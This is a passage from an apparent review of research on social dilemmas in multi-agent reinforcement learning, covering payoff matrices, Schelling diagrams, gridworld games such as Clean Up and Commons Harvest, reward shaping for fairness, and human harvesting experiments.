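In Gathering, agents trained for 40 million steps fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, which combine greed and fear. The greed arises because a player who removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

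The second environment, Wolfpack, rewards players for working together. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, with a bonus for each if both are in range. The bonus represents two wolves' ability to protect a carcass that a lone wolf might lose to scavengers. The researchers varied the capture distance and the bonus, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

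Cooperation by this measure rose with both the bonus and the capture distance. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. However, a larger capture distance lets a wolf count as present while standing further away, so the measure could rise even if the wolves moved exactly as before.

The matrices for Wolfpack included prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and a third dilemma called Chicken, depending on the settings. In Leibo and colleagues' example of Chicken, R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0. A player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate. Chicken has greed without fear, the reverse of a Stag Hunt.

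### More than two players

With five players and two policies, a full payoff table has 32 cells with five payoffs in each. Hughes and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the matrix with a Schelling diagram. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, so the diagram uses two lines to plot the payoffs to cooperating and defecting against the number of other players who cooperate.

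The linear public goods game shows how to read one. Take the four-player game from the first section, and suppose that everyone contributes either everything or nothing, so that each contribution returns 8 tokens to every player. If *x* of the other players contribute, the payoffs are

$$C(x) = 8(x+1), \qquad D(x) = 20 + 8x$$

where *C* is for contributing and *D* is for keeping the tokens. Both lines rise as more people contribute, but *D* is always 12 tokens higher.

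For *N* players, the conditions for a dilemma become:

- Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect: *C*(*N* − 1) > *D*(0).
- A cooperator does better when all the others cooperate than when none do: *C*(*N* − 1) > *C*(0).
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when most others do (greed), or both.

This list has no counterpart to the rule that 2R must exceed T + S, so a game can qualify even if the group would earn more if some members defected. That could well happen in Clean Up, where extra cleaners may add little. The diagram also assumes players are in the same position, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that the definitions apply only to symmetrical games.

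The review also describes the minimum viable coalition, which is the smallest number of players who must cooperate for each of them to do better than if everyone defected. In the public goods game above, that number is three. Two contributors would get 16 tokens each, less than the 20 they would have kept, while three would get 24 each.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, drew a Schelling diagram for people playing Clean Up. Their paper appears to be an earlier account of the human experiment that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. These are the average payoffs at the ends of the two lines, next to those for the public goods game:

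| | Public goods game, four players (tokens) | Clean Up, five people (apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates, *D*(0) | 20 | 109.6 |
| A lone cooperator, *C*(0) | 8 | 150.0 |
| Everyone cooperates, *C*(*N* − 1) | 32 | 372.2 |
| A lone defector, *D*(*N* − 1) | 44 | 465.5 |

Clean Up shows greed, since the lone defector did better than people in fully cooperative groups. It doesn't show fear, because a lone cooperator collected more apples than people in groups where nobody cooperated. The minimum viable coalition was therefore one person rather than three.

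On these figures, Clean Up is closer to Chicken than to the linear public goods game. A player who cares only about their own apples and expects nobody else to clean should clean, whereas a selfish player of the public goods game should never contribute. If people cooperate more in Clean Up, the different payoffs may be enough to explain it, without reputation, communication or space.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that McKee and colleagues counted someone as a cooperator if they contributed in at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps. They chose this cut-off with a statistical method that makes the people within each category as similar as possible. Five people who each cleaned for 75 steps would all fall below it, but their total of 375 steps would exceed the average of 337 for a group playing anonymously. A group with no cooperators by this definition could therefore have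 had a fairly clean river.

People also chose how much to clean, so groups with one cooperator may have differed in other ways from groups with none. The gap between 150.0 and 109.6 may therefore not be what a person would gain by starting to clean. The significance tests treated episodes as independent, even though the same 24 groups supplied all of them.

The diagram includes apples but not fines. Players could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, so three fines would have more than cancelled the lone defector's advantage of 93 apples. Clean Up with punishment may therefore be a milder dilemma than it appears in the diagram.

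Other researchers assigned the roles of cooperator and defector in advance. Hughes and colleagues made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their own. *OpenSocialJax* used one language model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, for every player and changed only a paragraph of its instructions between roles.

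| Source | Cooperators | Defectors | Result for Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues (2018) | Agents with a small group reward | Agents that can't clean | Greed |
| McKee and colleagues | People who contributed in 76 steps or more | People who contributed in fewer | Greed, no fear |
| Guo and colleagues | Agents trained on the group's reward | Agents trained on their own reward | Greed; apples need at least three cleaners |
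| *OpenSocialJax* | A model told to care about the whole group | The same model told to care only about its own score | Greed, no fear |

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also reports greed in Clean Up. This agreement is reassuring because these researchers defined a defector so differently. The size of the coalition needed varies more between studies. One person was enough in the human data, while Guo and colleagues' version needs three cleaners before any apples grow.

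The results for Commons Harvest differ on the type of dilemma. In the open version of the game that Guo and colleagues tested, an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, so the dilemma comes from fear. A single defector does great damage because it eats the last apple in a patch. In the *OpenSocialJax* version, an agent does better by defecting however many others cooperate, so both fear and greed are present. The two environments have different players and different rules for ripening and regrowth, so we can't tell which change produced the second result. *OpenSocialJax* also ran only three episodes for each mix of players, although each episode had five trials.

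Researchers can also use these diagrams to check a translation from matrix to map. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) does this for a spatial Stag Hunt. Hunting hare gives a reasonable reward whatever the others do, while hunting stag gives a larger reward if at least one other player joins in and may give none otherwise. Putting two stags on the map instead of one makes hunting stag less risky, so a designer who wants to keep a particular dilemma has to recheck the payoffs after changing the map.

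### The same dilemma can be harder to learn

Gathering and Wolfpack both produce prisoner's dilemmas at some settings, so the matrices alone give little reason to expect different behaviour in the two games. Leibo and colleagues looked for a difference by changing the agents while keeping the rules the same.

Two of the changes had similar effects in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering this makes sense, because attacking a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less, perhaps because they had more chance to learn to dodge the beam in Gathering or to coordinate in Wolfpack.

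Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks' greater capacity to learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A peaceful player in Gathering can mostly ignore its rival and pick apples, but an aggressive one has to track a moving target and aim. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only has to follow the prey, while a cooperative one also has to take account of its partner.

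They conclude that two environments can share a type of payoff matrix and still differ in which behaviour is easier to learn, and that no adjustment to the payoffs can capture this difference. If they are right, a researcher who models a fishery as a prisoner's dilemma omits how easy or difficult restraint and conflict are for the people who fish there, even if every payoff is correct.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiment compared only two network sizes in each game, and the default network had just two hidden layers of 32 units. A network large enough to learn both behaviours easily might show no such difference. The researchers also didn't measure difficulty separately. They could have timed how long an agent took to learn each behaviour against a fixed partner, or given agents both finished policies and let them choose one. If agents given finished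 policies still chose differently in the two games, the difficulty of learning couldn't explain the difference.

The measure of aggression adds to the uncertainty because it counts shots rather than hits. An agent with a small network might fire rarely because it never learned how the beam could help it. We could call that agent cooperative based on its behavior, but we would still know little about what it would do if it could aim.

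The games have the same type of matrix, but not necessarily the same payoffs. A prisoner's dilemma gives players different incentives if defecting gains 100 apples instead of 5, whether they play in a gridworld or on paper. A fair test would match the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

The payoff matrix might change with the size of the agents' networks, because the payoffs come from playing trained policies and an agent with better aim should earn more by attacking. Estimating T (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) separately for small and large networks might show that the larger ones face a stronger temptation to defect in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues report their matrices by environmental setting, not by network size, so their results don't rule out this effect.

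### How much depends on the choice of policies

If the matrix depends on the players' skill, it also depends on where they trained. Leibo and colleagues estimated payoffs in versions of Gathering where apples were scarce, using cooperators that had trained where apples were plentiful. These cooperators may have had little practice at dodging. Cooperators trained among aggressive agents might survive longer, which would raise S and could remove the fear.

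In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) avoid the behavioural cut-off by defining cooperation through its results. Two policies are cooperative if they earn the largest possible combined total. A game is a social dilemma if no such pair is an equilibrium, so that someone can always gain by exploiting a partner committed to cooperating. In practice, they find cooperative policies by rewarding each agent for both players' points, and defecting policies by rewarding each agent only for its own.

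This definition is clearer, but it depends on how well the agents are trained. When Guo and colleagues rewarded agents in Clean Up for the group's total, the average return was 970, compared with 1,780 when another player's point counted half as much as an agent's own. They suggest that a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. The cooperators in their Schelling diagram come from the agents with the fully shared reward, so the diagram probably understates what cooperation in Clean Up can achieve.

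A bigger limitation is that in the matrix, each player chooses a policy once and can't change it. In a real episode, players watch each other and can respond. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that tracks how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

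Suppose we add a responsive policy like this one to the invented table from earlier. It earns 300 against a cooperator or another responsive player. Against a defector, it loses a little before retaliating and finishes with 170 to the defector's 190.

| Apples to you (invented) | The other cooperates | The other defects | The other responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 300 | 120 | 300 |
| You defect | 360 | 180 | 190 |
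| You respond | 300 | 170 | 300 |

With only the first two policies, mutual defection was the only equilibrium. Now two responsive players are also in equilibrium, because switching to defection would cut a player's payoff from 300 to 190. Cooperation has become stable in the same environment because the table now includes a policy that uses the repeated contact within an episode.

When researchers show that a gridworld is a sequential social dilemma, they show that one set of policies can exploit another. This doesn't prove that selfish players must fail to cooperate in it. Researchers can get a fuller picture by using a payoff table with more than two rows. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) treats each distinct style of play as a strategy and estimates payoffs for every combination, though the researcher still has to find the styles that matter.

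### Can a matrix game include skill?

Leibo and colleagues' claim would be weaker if adding costs or mistakes to a matrix game could produce the same effect. A simple execution cost would not, because the time an agent spends aiming already reduces the number of apples it collects. The measured payoffs therefore include that cost, and subtracting it would count it twice.

Mistakes are more promising. In the invented example, a peaceful player earns 300 against a cooperator, and a successful attacker earns 360. Suppose an attacker who keeps missing earns only 200. A clumsy agent that succeeds half the time can then expect 280 from attacking, so it does better to stay peaceful. A skilled agent that succeeds 90% of the time can expect 344, so it does better to attack. If the other payoffs stay the same, the clumsy agent is in the Stag Hunt from earlier and the skilled one is in a prisoner's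 dilemma.

In Wolfpack, the joint hunt would carry the risk of failure instead, so greater skill would favour cooperation. A matrix game with a separate failure rate for each action can therefore reproduce both of the results for network size. However, the researcher would need to know which action is difficult, and this can't be worked out from the payoffs alone. Leibo and colleagues found out by running the gridworlds.

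Fixed failure rates also leave out learning. The clumsy agent loses 20 apples on average when it attacks, so it may stop attacking before its skill improves. Another agent with the same initial ability might keep practising, reach a 90% success rate and attack from then on. The two agents would behave differently permanently because their early experience differed.

Both effects can occur without a map. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players remember only the previous round, learning can settle on constant defection more readily than on policies that sustain cooperation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learning agents on a network, each playing a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game with four fixed neighbours. The random actions agents take to explore can undermine cooperation,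 even though the payoff table never changes.

An experimenter could therefore study the effect of skill without a gridworld, for instance with a matrix game in which each attempt to defect makes the next one more likely to succeed. The chance of success would depend on how much each player had practised, so the game would need more than one state. That would make it a Markov game, but a very small one, with no map to move through and no hidden information.

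## What have learning agents shown in spatial dilemmas?

Learning agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves usually fail to cooperate in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Researchers found this in the first experiments, in 2017 and 2018, and faster software hasn't changed it. Since then, they have mostly studied what must be added to the world or to the agents' rewards for groups to do better.

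### How selfish learners do

The best current figures come from Guo and colleagues, who trained agents in nine environments. Their software runs Clean Up roughly 50 to 140 times faster than Melting Pot 2.0, so researchers can repeat training under many conditions. Each agent learned through independent PPO, a standard method that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than expected and treats the other players as part of the environment.

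They also trained agents that received part of one another's rewards. The column headings in this table show how much another player's point counts relative to an agent's own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (fully shared). The entries are average returns.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
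| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with tokens | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Selfish agents earned nothing in Clean Up. They cleaned about 9 river tiles on average, compared with about 110 for agents with a fully shared reward. On the open Harvest map, selfish agents left about one apple standing, compared with about 24 for agents with a fully shared reward.

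The zero may partly reflect the agents' failure to discover what cleaning does, rather than selfishness alone. In this version of Clean Up, no apples grow until at least three players clean, so an agent that tries cleaning alone gets no reward to learn from. The success of the shared reward doesn't show which explanation is right, because rewarding each agent for everyone's apples changes both its incentives and how often it gets useful feedback.

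The failure does not seem to come from the spatial setting either. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents frequently fail to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no map. Repetition gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, but agents that learn independently often fail to discover it. Mutual defection earns 1 point per encounter in the game in the last row of the table and nothing in Clean Up, so the selfish agents in that row look more successful, with over half of the best score.

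A map's layout seems to affect how much reward sharing a group needs. When another player's apple counted a quarter as much as an agent's own, groups earned 70 on the open map, 136 on the map whose rooms had two entrances and 191 on the map whose rooms had one. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder when the orchard is undivided. The maps also differ in other ways, so an experiment that changed only the walls would provide better evidence.

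*OpenSocialJax*, the newer benchmark based on these two games, has so far tested only language models. It describes training learning agents for its hidden rules as an open challenge.

### Territory in the commons

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied 12 selfish agents in an early version of Commons Harvest. Agents could hit each other with a "time-out beam" that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent lost points, but the shooter spent time aiming and the target couldn't pick apples while it was out.

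They measured four things, because one agent's reward says little about how the group is doing. Efficiency is the group's total reward. Peace is the amount of time that agents spend in play rather than in time-out. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their apples, so a group that picks steadily for 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a group that strips the map by the halfway point scores about 250. Equality is

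$$E = 1 - \frac{D}{2\bar R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average number of apples per agent and *D* is the average difference between two agents' harvests, taken over every possible pairing, including each agent with itself. If all 12 collect the same number, *E* is 1, and if one agent collects everything, it is 1/12.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since nobody else could take the apples it left. With 12 agents, learning went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents were still poor at finding apples, and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became good enough to strip the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. The group's harvest began to recover from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

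The recovery came from agents learning to tag rivals with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With some players always in time-out, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. A researcher who looked only at efficiency would therefore think cooperation had returned, even though peace was falling. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses the same kind of environment, likewise attributes sustainability to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

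This part of the result probably doesn't need a map, because players in a repeated game about how much to take from a common pool could get the same relief by suspending one another for a few rounds. A map is necessary for territory, which appeared in a separate experiment where only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. That agent kept to a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and harvested sustainably inside. The others stripped most of the rest of the map and collected fewer apples than it did.

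In a third experiment, every agent could tag, and the walls differed between maps. Three maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, but their regions had one entrance each, three entrances each, or no walls. Inequality was greatest where a single entrance made a region easy to defend. The first agent to learn how to defend a region could take most of the reward for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded on the basic one-entrance map, but on a fourth map, where one region had denser and faster-growing apples, the other agents never caught up.

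The apples were the same on the first three maps, so the walls are a good explanation for the difference in equality. They mattered partly because agents learned at different speeds. If all 12 agents had started with equally good policies for defending a doorway, the same walls might have produced a different distribution.

Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram for tagging. Late in training, an agent did better with a tagging policy no matter how many others used one, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group would have earned the most if seven agents had not tagged. Excluding some agents protected the orchard, but agents had an incentive to tag more than was best for the group.

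Selfish agents don't always benefit from territory. In the rooms with one entrance, Guo and colleagues' agents earned only 71, hardly more than on the open map. Apples regrew more slowly than in the 2017 version, with a maximum chance of 2.5% per step instead of 10%. The learning algorithms, maps and consequences of a hit also differed, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit.

### Learning to enforce a rule

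The agents in these experiments tagged rivals for their own benefit and had no rule about who deserved to be tagged. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to enforce a rule and found that an apparently pointless rule can help them learn a useful one.

Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, looked for berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, berries were worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the loss. Berries were plentiful enough that agents didn't compete for them, so this wasn't a commons problem.

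A 2021 manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked the eater with a colour that the other agents could see but the eater couldn't. In the third, eating either the poisonous berry or a harmless one marked the eater.

Firing a punishment beam cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. If the target was marked, though, the shooter gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Suppose a fraction *p* of an agent's hits are on marked players. Its average gain per hit is then

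$$15p - 20(1-p) = 35p - 20$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Agents that punished indiscriminately would lose points. The first thing the populations learned was to punish unmarked players less often.

Even a correct punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points, since the target lost 35 and the shooter gained 15. The groups still earned more with the rule against poison than with no rules, and adding the pointless rule raised their earnings further. Köster and colleagues argue that the second taboo gives agents more practice at spotting and hitting marked players, since the skill is the same for both berries. Once enforcement is reliable, punishment follows soon after eating the poison, so agents can learn to avoid the poison without connecting it to a loss 100 steps later.

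An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), supports this explanation. It found the better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. We would expect that from extra practice, which should matter less once the agents can enforce the rule well.

The effect depends more on skill and delay than on location. Players have little to practise in an ordinary economic game with a "punish" button, but the same effect might appear in a game without a map if violations were hard to recognise.

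The researchers supplied the taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing marked players. The experiment can therefore explain how agents learn to enforce a rule when enforcement is rewarded, but not where the rule comes from or why anyone would enforce it when doing so lowers their own reward.

### Adding fairness to the reward

Researchers have also used ideas from economic games to change what agents are rewarded for. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula, which reduces a player's payoff when they earn less or more than others.

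The formula compares payoffs at the end of a game, but in a gridworld players eat apples at different moments. If agents compared rewards at each step, anyone who ate an apple would be ahead of everyone who happened not to eat at that instant. Each agent therefore compared fading totals,

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

where $r_i^t$ is player *i*'s reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. Agents could see these totals for every player.

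This changes what the fairness weights mean. The strongest results came with a weight of 5 on being behind (α) and only 0.05 on being ahead (β). In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma worked through earlier, β had to be above 0.25 before it changed anyone's choice. In the gridworld the penalty comes back at every step until the total fades. Suppose γλ is 0.97 (an invented value), γ is 0.99 and nobody else has eaten recently. Then the total penalty for eating one apple is about

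$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.97} \approx 1.3$$

which is more than the apple is worth. A weight that looks tiny next to those in the economic literature can have a large effect here, so researchers can't simply copy values from one kind of test to the other.

The two kinds of aversion worked in different games:

| | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement |
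| Aversion to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when one agent in five has it |

In Clean Up, an agent penalized for being ahead can quickly reduce that penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. Agents soon learn this by trial and error. In groups where all five agents were penalized for being ahead, two of them regularly did a lot of the cleaning. An agent that is behind can narrow the gap by firing a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. But losing 50 points in the orchard does little to teach the target to go to the river and clean.

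In Commons Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples unpicked. An agent that dislikes being ahead gets a penalty whenever it has eaten more than others, whether it took the apples from a full patch or a nearly empty one, so the penalty tells it little about when to hold back. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is eating fastest, which punishes players while they are overharvesting. Players then learn restraint to avoid fines. Each fine destroys 51 points, however, and Hughes and colleagues report that the groups lost huge amounts of reward this way.

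Their theoretical argument also explains why aversion to being ahead needs company. Suppose that in the short term defectors earn *d* and cooperators earn a smaller amount *c*, and that *x* of *N* players cooperate. The average payoff is $d - (d-c)x/N$, so a defector is $(d-c)x/N$ ahead of the average. If *g* is the weight on being ahead, defecting is worth

$$d - g\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

When *x* of the *N* players are already cooperating, cooperating is better if *gx/N* is greater than 1. With *g* = 2, more than half of the players must already be cooperating. If nobody cooperates, no one is ahead, so the penalty for being ahead is zero. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning happens to produce several cooperators in Clean Up but not in Commons Harvest, which lets aversion to being ahead encourage more cooperation in Clean Up.

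They also delayed the fairness signal, and its benefit disappeared. In a one-shot game, inequity aversion affects only what a player prefers, because all payoffs arrive together. In these gridworlds it also provides an early warning, because the penalty comes long before the river fills with waste or the orchard runs out. An agent that cooperates when this term is added to its reward might only have needed faster feedback. People who understand what a dirty river will do don't need that feedback, so their sense of fairness may serve a different purpose.

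### Groups with different preferences

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* asks whether it helps if agents differ in how much they care about others. The 2020 study borrows a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which represents a preference as an angle. If an agent earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the current angle is

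$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

and the agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between this angle and its preferred one. An agent with a preferred angle of 45° wants equal rewards, and one with 90° wants the others to have everything.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The agents played Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which a patch dies only when someone eats its last apple. These are some of the average collective returns, with standard deviations in brackets:

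| Preferred angle | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, all the same | 588 (102) | −10 (12) |
| 45°, all the same | 666 (52) | 1 (2) |
| 45° on average, varied | 764 (236) | 6 (7) |
| 60° on average, varied | 861 (122) | 319 (335) |
| 75° on average, varied | 1,168 (233) | 1,939 (561) |
| 90°, all the same | 1,553 (248) | 564 (235) |

Agents that wanted equal rewards did almost as badly in Clean Up as selfish ones. This may be because the angle in the formula depends only on how the group divides its rewards, not on their size, so a 45° agent incurs no penalty when everyone has equally little. Agents closer to 90° have a reason to produce apples for others. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their version of Clean Up, where identical agents earned 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°.

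The highest score in Clean Up went to the varied populations averaging 75°, but variety may not be the reason. No population had every agent at 75°, and no varied population averaged 90°, so the comparison changes both the average preference and the variety. At 45°, varied populations did slightly better than identical ones in both games, but the gap was small compared with the differences between runs. Guo and colleagues' results don't resolve this. Their identical agents did best in Clean Up with a half-shared reward, which suggests that moderate concern for others is enough, but when preferences were set as angles, they did best at 90°. Training identical agents at 75° would be a simple test of whether variety matters.

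*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* finds that, even without a spatial environment, differences in learning speed alone can determine whether a population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma ends in constant defection or stable cooperation.

Another weakness of the identical altruists was that a small proportion of agents received most of the rewards, and some specialised in helping regardless of who else was in the group. An agent that always cleans does well among partners that always eat, but it may be useless in a group that already has enough cleaners.

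### Unfamiliar partners

High scores in training can hide this problem, because the agents keep meeting partners from the same population. Melting Pot 2.0, the collection of environments described earlier, tests for it. Researchers first train a population of agents in one of the environments, by any method. They then stop the learning and group some of these agents with background players supplied with Melting Pot, which were trained separately and kept out of the agents' training. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. Their score is their own average reward, excluding the background players' rewards.

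In the Clean Up scenario with four altruistic cleaners, the tested agents score best by staying in the orchard. If the background players never clean, the tested agents have to clean or there will be nothing to eat. An agent that always cleans or never cleans will therefore do badly in one of the two scenarios. The best agent works out which kind of partners it has and acts accordingly.

The score therefore reflects an agent's abilities as well as its willingness to cooperate. A tested agent has to find apples, aim the cleaning beam, recognise what its partners are doing and adjust. Two agents could be equally willing to clean and get very different scores because one navigates better on an unfamiliar part of the map. An agent could also raise its score by exploiting generous partners, since their losses don't count against it. Melting Pot is a good test of whether agents can cope with unfamiliar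 partners, but researchers need additional measures to assess willingness to cooperate.

Counting cooperative acts can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Commons Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. Their altruistic agents sometimes left apples for others that nobody picked, which raised the cooperation score but reduced the group's harvest. In extreme cases, agents picked no apples at all and still scored high on cooperation.

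### From a matrix game to a gridworld

If gridworlds and matrix games test the same thing, an algorithm that cooperates in one should cooperate in the other. Inequity aversion partly meets this standard. Hughes and colleagues built gridworld versions of the dictator game, with two players in separate rooms. In one version, all the apples start in the left room, and the player in that room can press a button that sends the remaining ones to the other room. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed it, even though this could only reduce their own harvest, while selfish agents did not. In another version, the poorer player could destroy the richer one's apples, and agents that disliked being behind did so for no material gain.

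This matches what the formula predicts for the economic game, but the gridworld adds little to the decision because an agent only has to choose whether to press a button. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, where agents have to discover how to reduce inequality, the same preferences worked in one game and had little effect in the other.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) tests a learning algorithm that uses voluntary commitments between agents. The algorithm does well in a social dilemma with a single state. The paper then tests it on a line of *N* cells, with one player starting at each end. At each step, both players see both positions and move forwards or backwards. For each cell further a player is from its starting end, it gains 1 point and the other player loses 2.

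On a line of five cells, each player gets 0 per step if both stay at home and 4 − 8 = −4 if both have crossed to the far end. If only one has crossed, that player gets 4 and the other gets −8. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Over 16 steps, the committing agents gradually learned to stay at home, but the comparison algorithms did not.

Success did carry over, but to a very simple kind of space. The players have positions and must keep cooperating for many steps, but they see everything and have no orchard to deplete or river to clean. This game hardly counts as a spatial environment under the definition used here. Commitments are also easier to state when the only choice is to move forwards or backwards. In Clean Up, two players who promise to "help with the river" still have to agree on who cleans when, and how much cleaning counts as keeping the promise.

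The comparison changes the players' options as well as their algorithm. Players who can make binding promises face a somewhat different dilemma from players who can't, even in theory. The result is therefore better evidence about whether commitment still works in games with many steps than about whether ordinary learning agents do.

### Do the added rewards assume the answer?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that it is circular. If researchers give agents a dislike of inequality and the agents then share the work more fairly, it isn't clear what the result explains.

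In their supplementary material, Hughes and colleagues address a version of the objection that the inequity-aversion formula has cooperation built into it. They reject training agents on the group's total reward because that would assume away the individual altruism they are studying. They want to find out which individual tendencies lead groups to cooperate. The formula contains nothing specific to rivers or apple patches, and agents still have to discover what to do about inequality. The researchers also point out that the formula's success depends on the task. If cooperation were built in, aversion to being behind should have worked in Clean Up as well.

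This is a good defence of the limited claim that certain preferences are enough to produce cooperation in certain environments. It doesn't explain why anyone has those preferences. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether agents could evolve inequity aversion instead of receiving it from a programmer. The objection applies less to the territory experiments, because those agents received no reward except apples. But they learned to remove their competitors, which few people would call cooperation.

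The critic has a better argument about how the weights were chosen. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for α and β and report where the results were strongest. In the 2020 study of social diversity, the researchers chose the strength of the social term that gave altruistic agents the highest collective returns. Because these settings were picked for their results, a good outcome shows that some setting works, but not that a typical one would. A stronger test would be to choose the weights in one environment and use the same weights in another.

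More recent work, including *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), still adds social terms to rewards in these two games. Adding a term can change the size of an agent's rewards, which can itself affect learning, so a group might improve for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) includes a useful control for this, which rescales each agent's own reward without using any information about the others. If those agents improve as much as the ones with a social preference, the preference didn't cause the improvement.

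## How do people cooperate in spatial dilemmas?

Selfish learning agents usually ruin a shared resource unless researchers change the agents' rewards or let them exclude one another from it. People bring their own social preferences to a gridworld and can read the instructions, but they also deplete a shared resource when they can't talk to one another. The best evidence about what helps people cooperate comes from Clean Up and from a harvesting game that groups play in real time on a shared grid. Both have close counterparts among economic games, so we can ask what the spatial setting adds.

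### Harvesting on a shared grid

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues had groups of five people collect tokens worth 2 cents each on a 29-by-29 grid. Each person moved a figure with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect a token from the figure's cell. A period lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens, enough to fill a quarter of the grid.

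Tokens grow back only next to other tokens, much as apples do in Commons Harvest. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, gives the rule for the same grid. Each second, an empty cell with *n* tokens among its eight neighbours fills with probability

$$p = 0.01\cdot\frac{n}{8}$$

If tokens cover a fraction *d* of the grid and are spread evenly, about 841(1 − *d*) cells are empty. Each empty cell fills with a probability of about 0.01*d* per second, so the grid gains roughly 8.41*d*(1 − *d*) tokens a second. This rate is 1.6 at the start and peaks at 2.1 when half the cells are full.

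The best plan is therefore to let the tokens spread over half the grid, harvest only as fast as they grow back, and collect everything just before time runs out. Janssen and colleagues estimate that a group could earn 665 tokens this way. A group that collects everything at once gets little more than the original 210 and has nothing left to harvest for the rest of the period.

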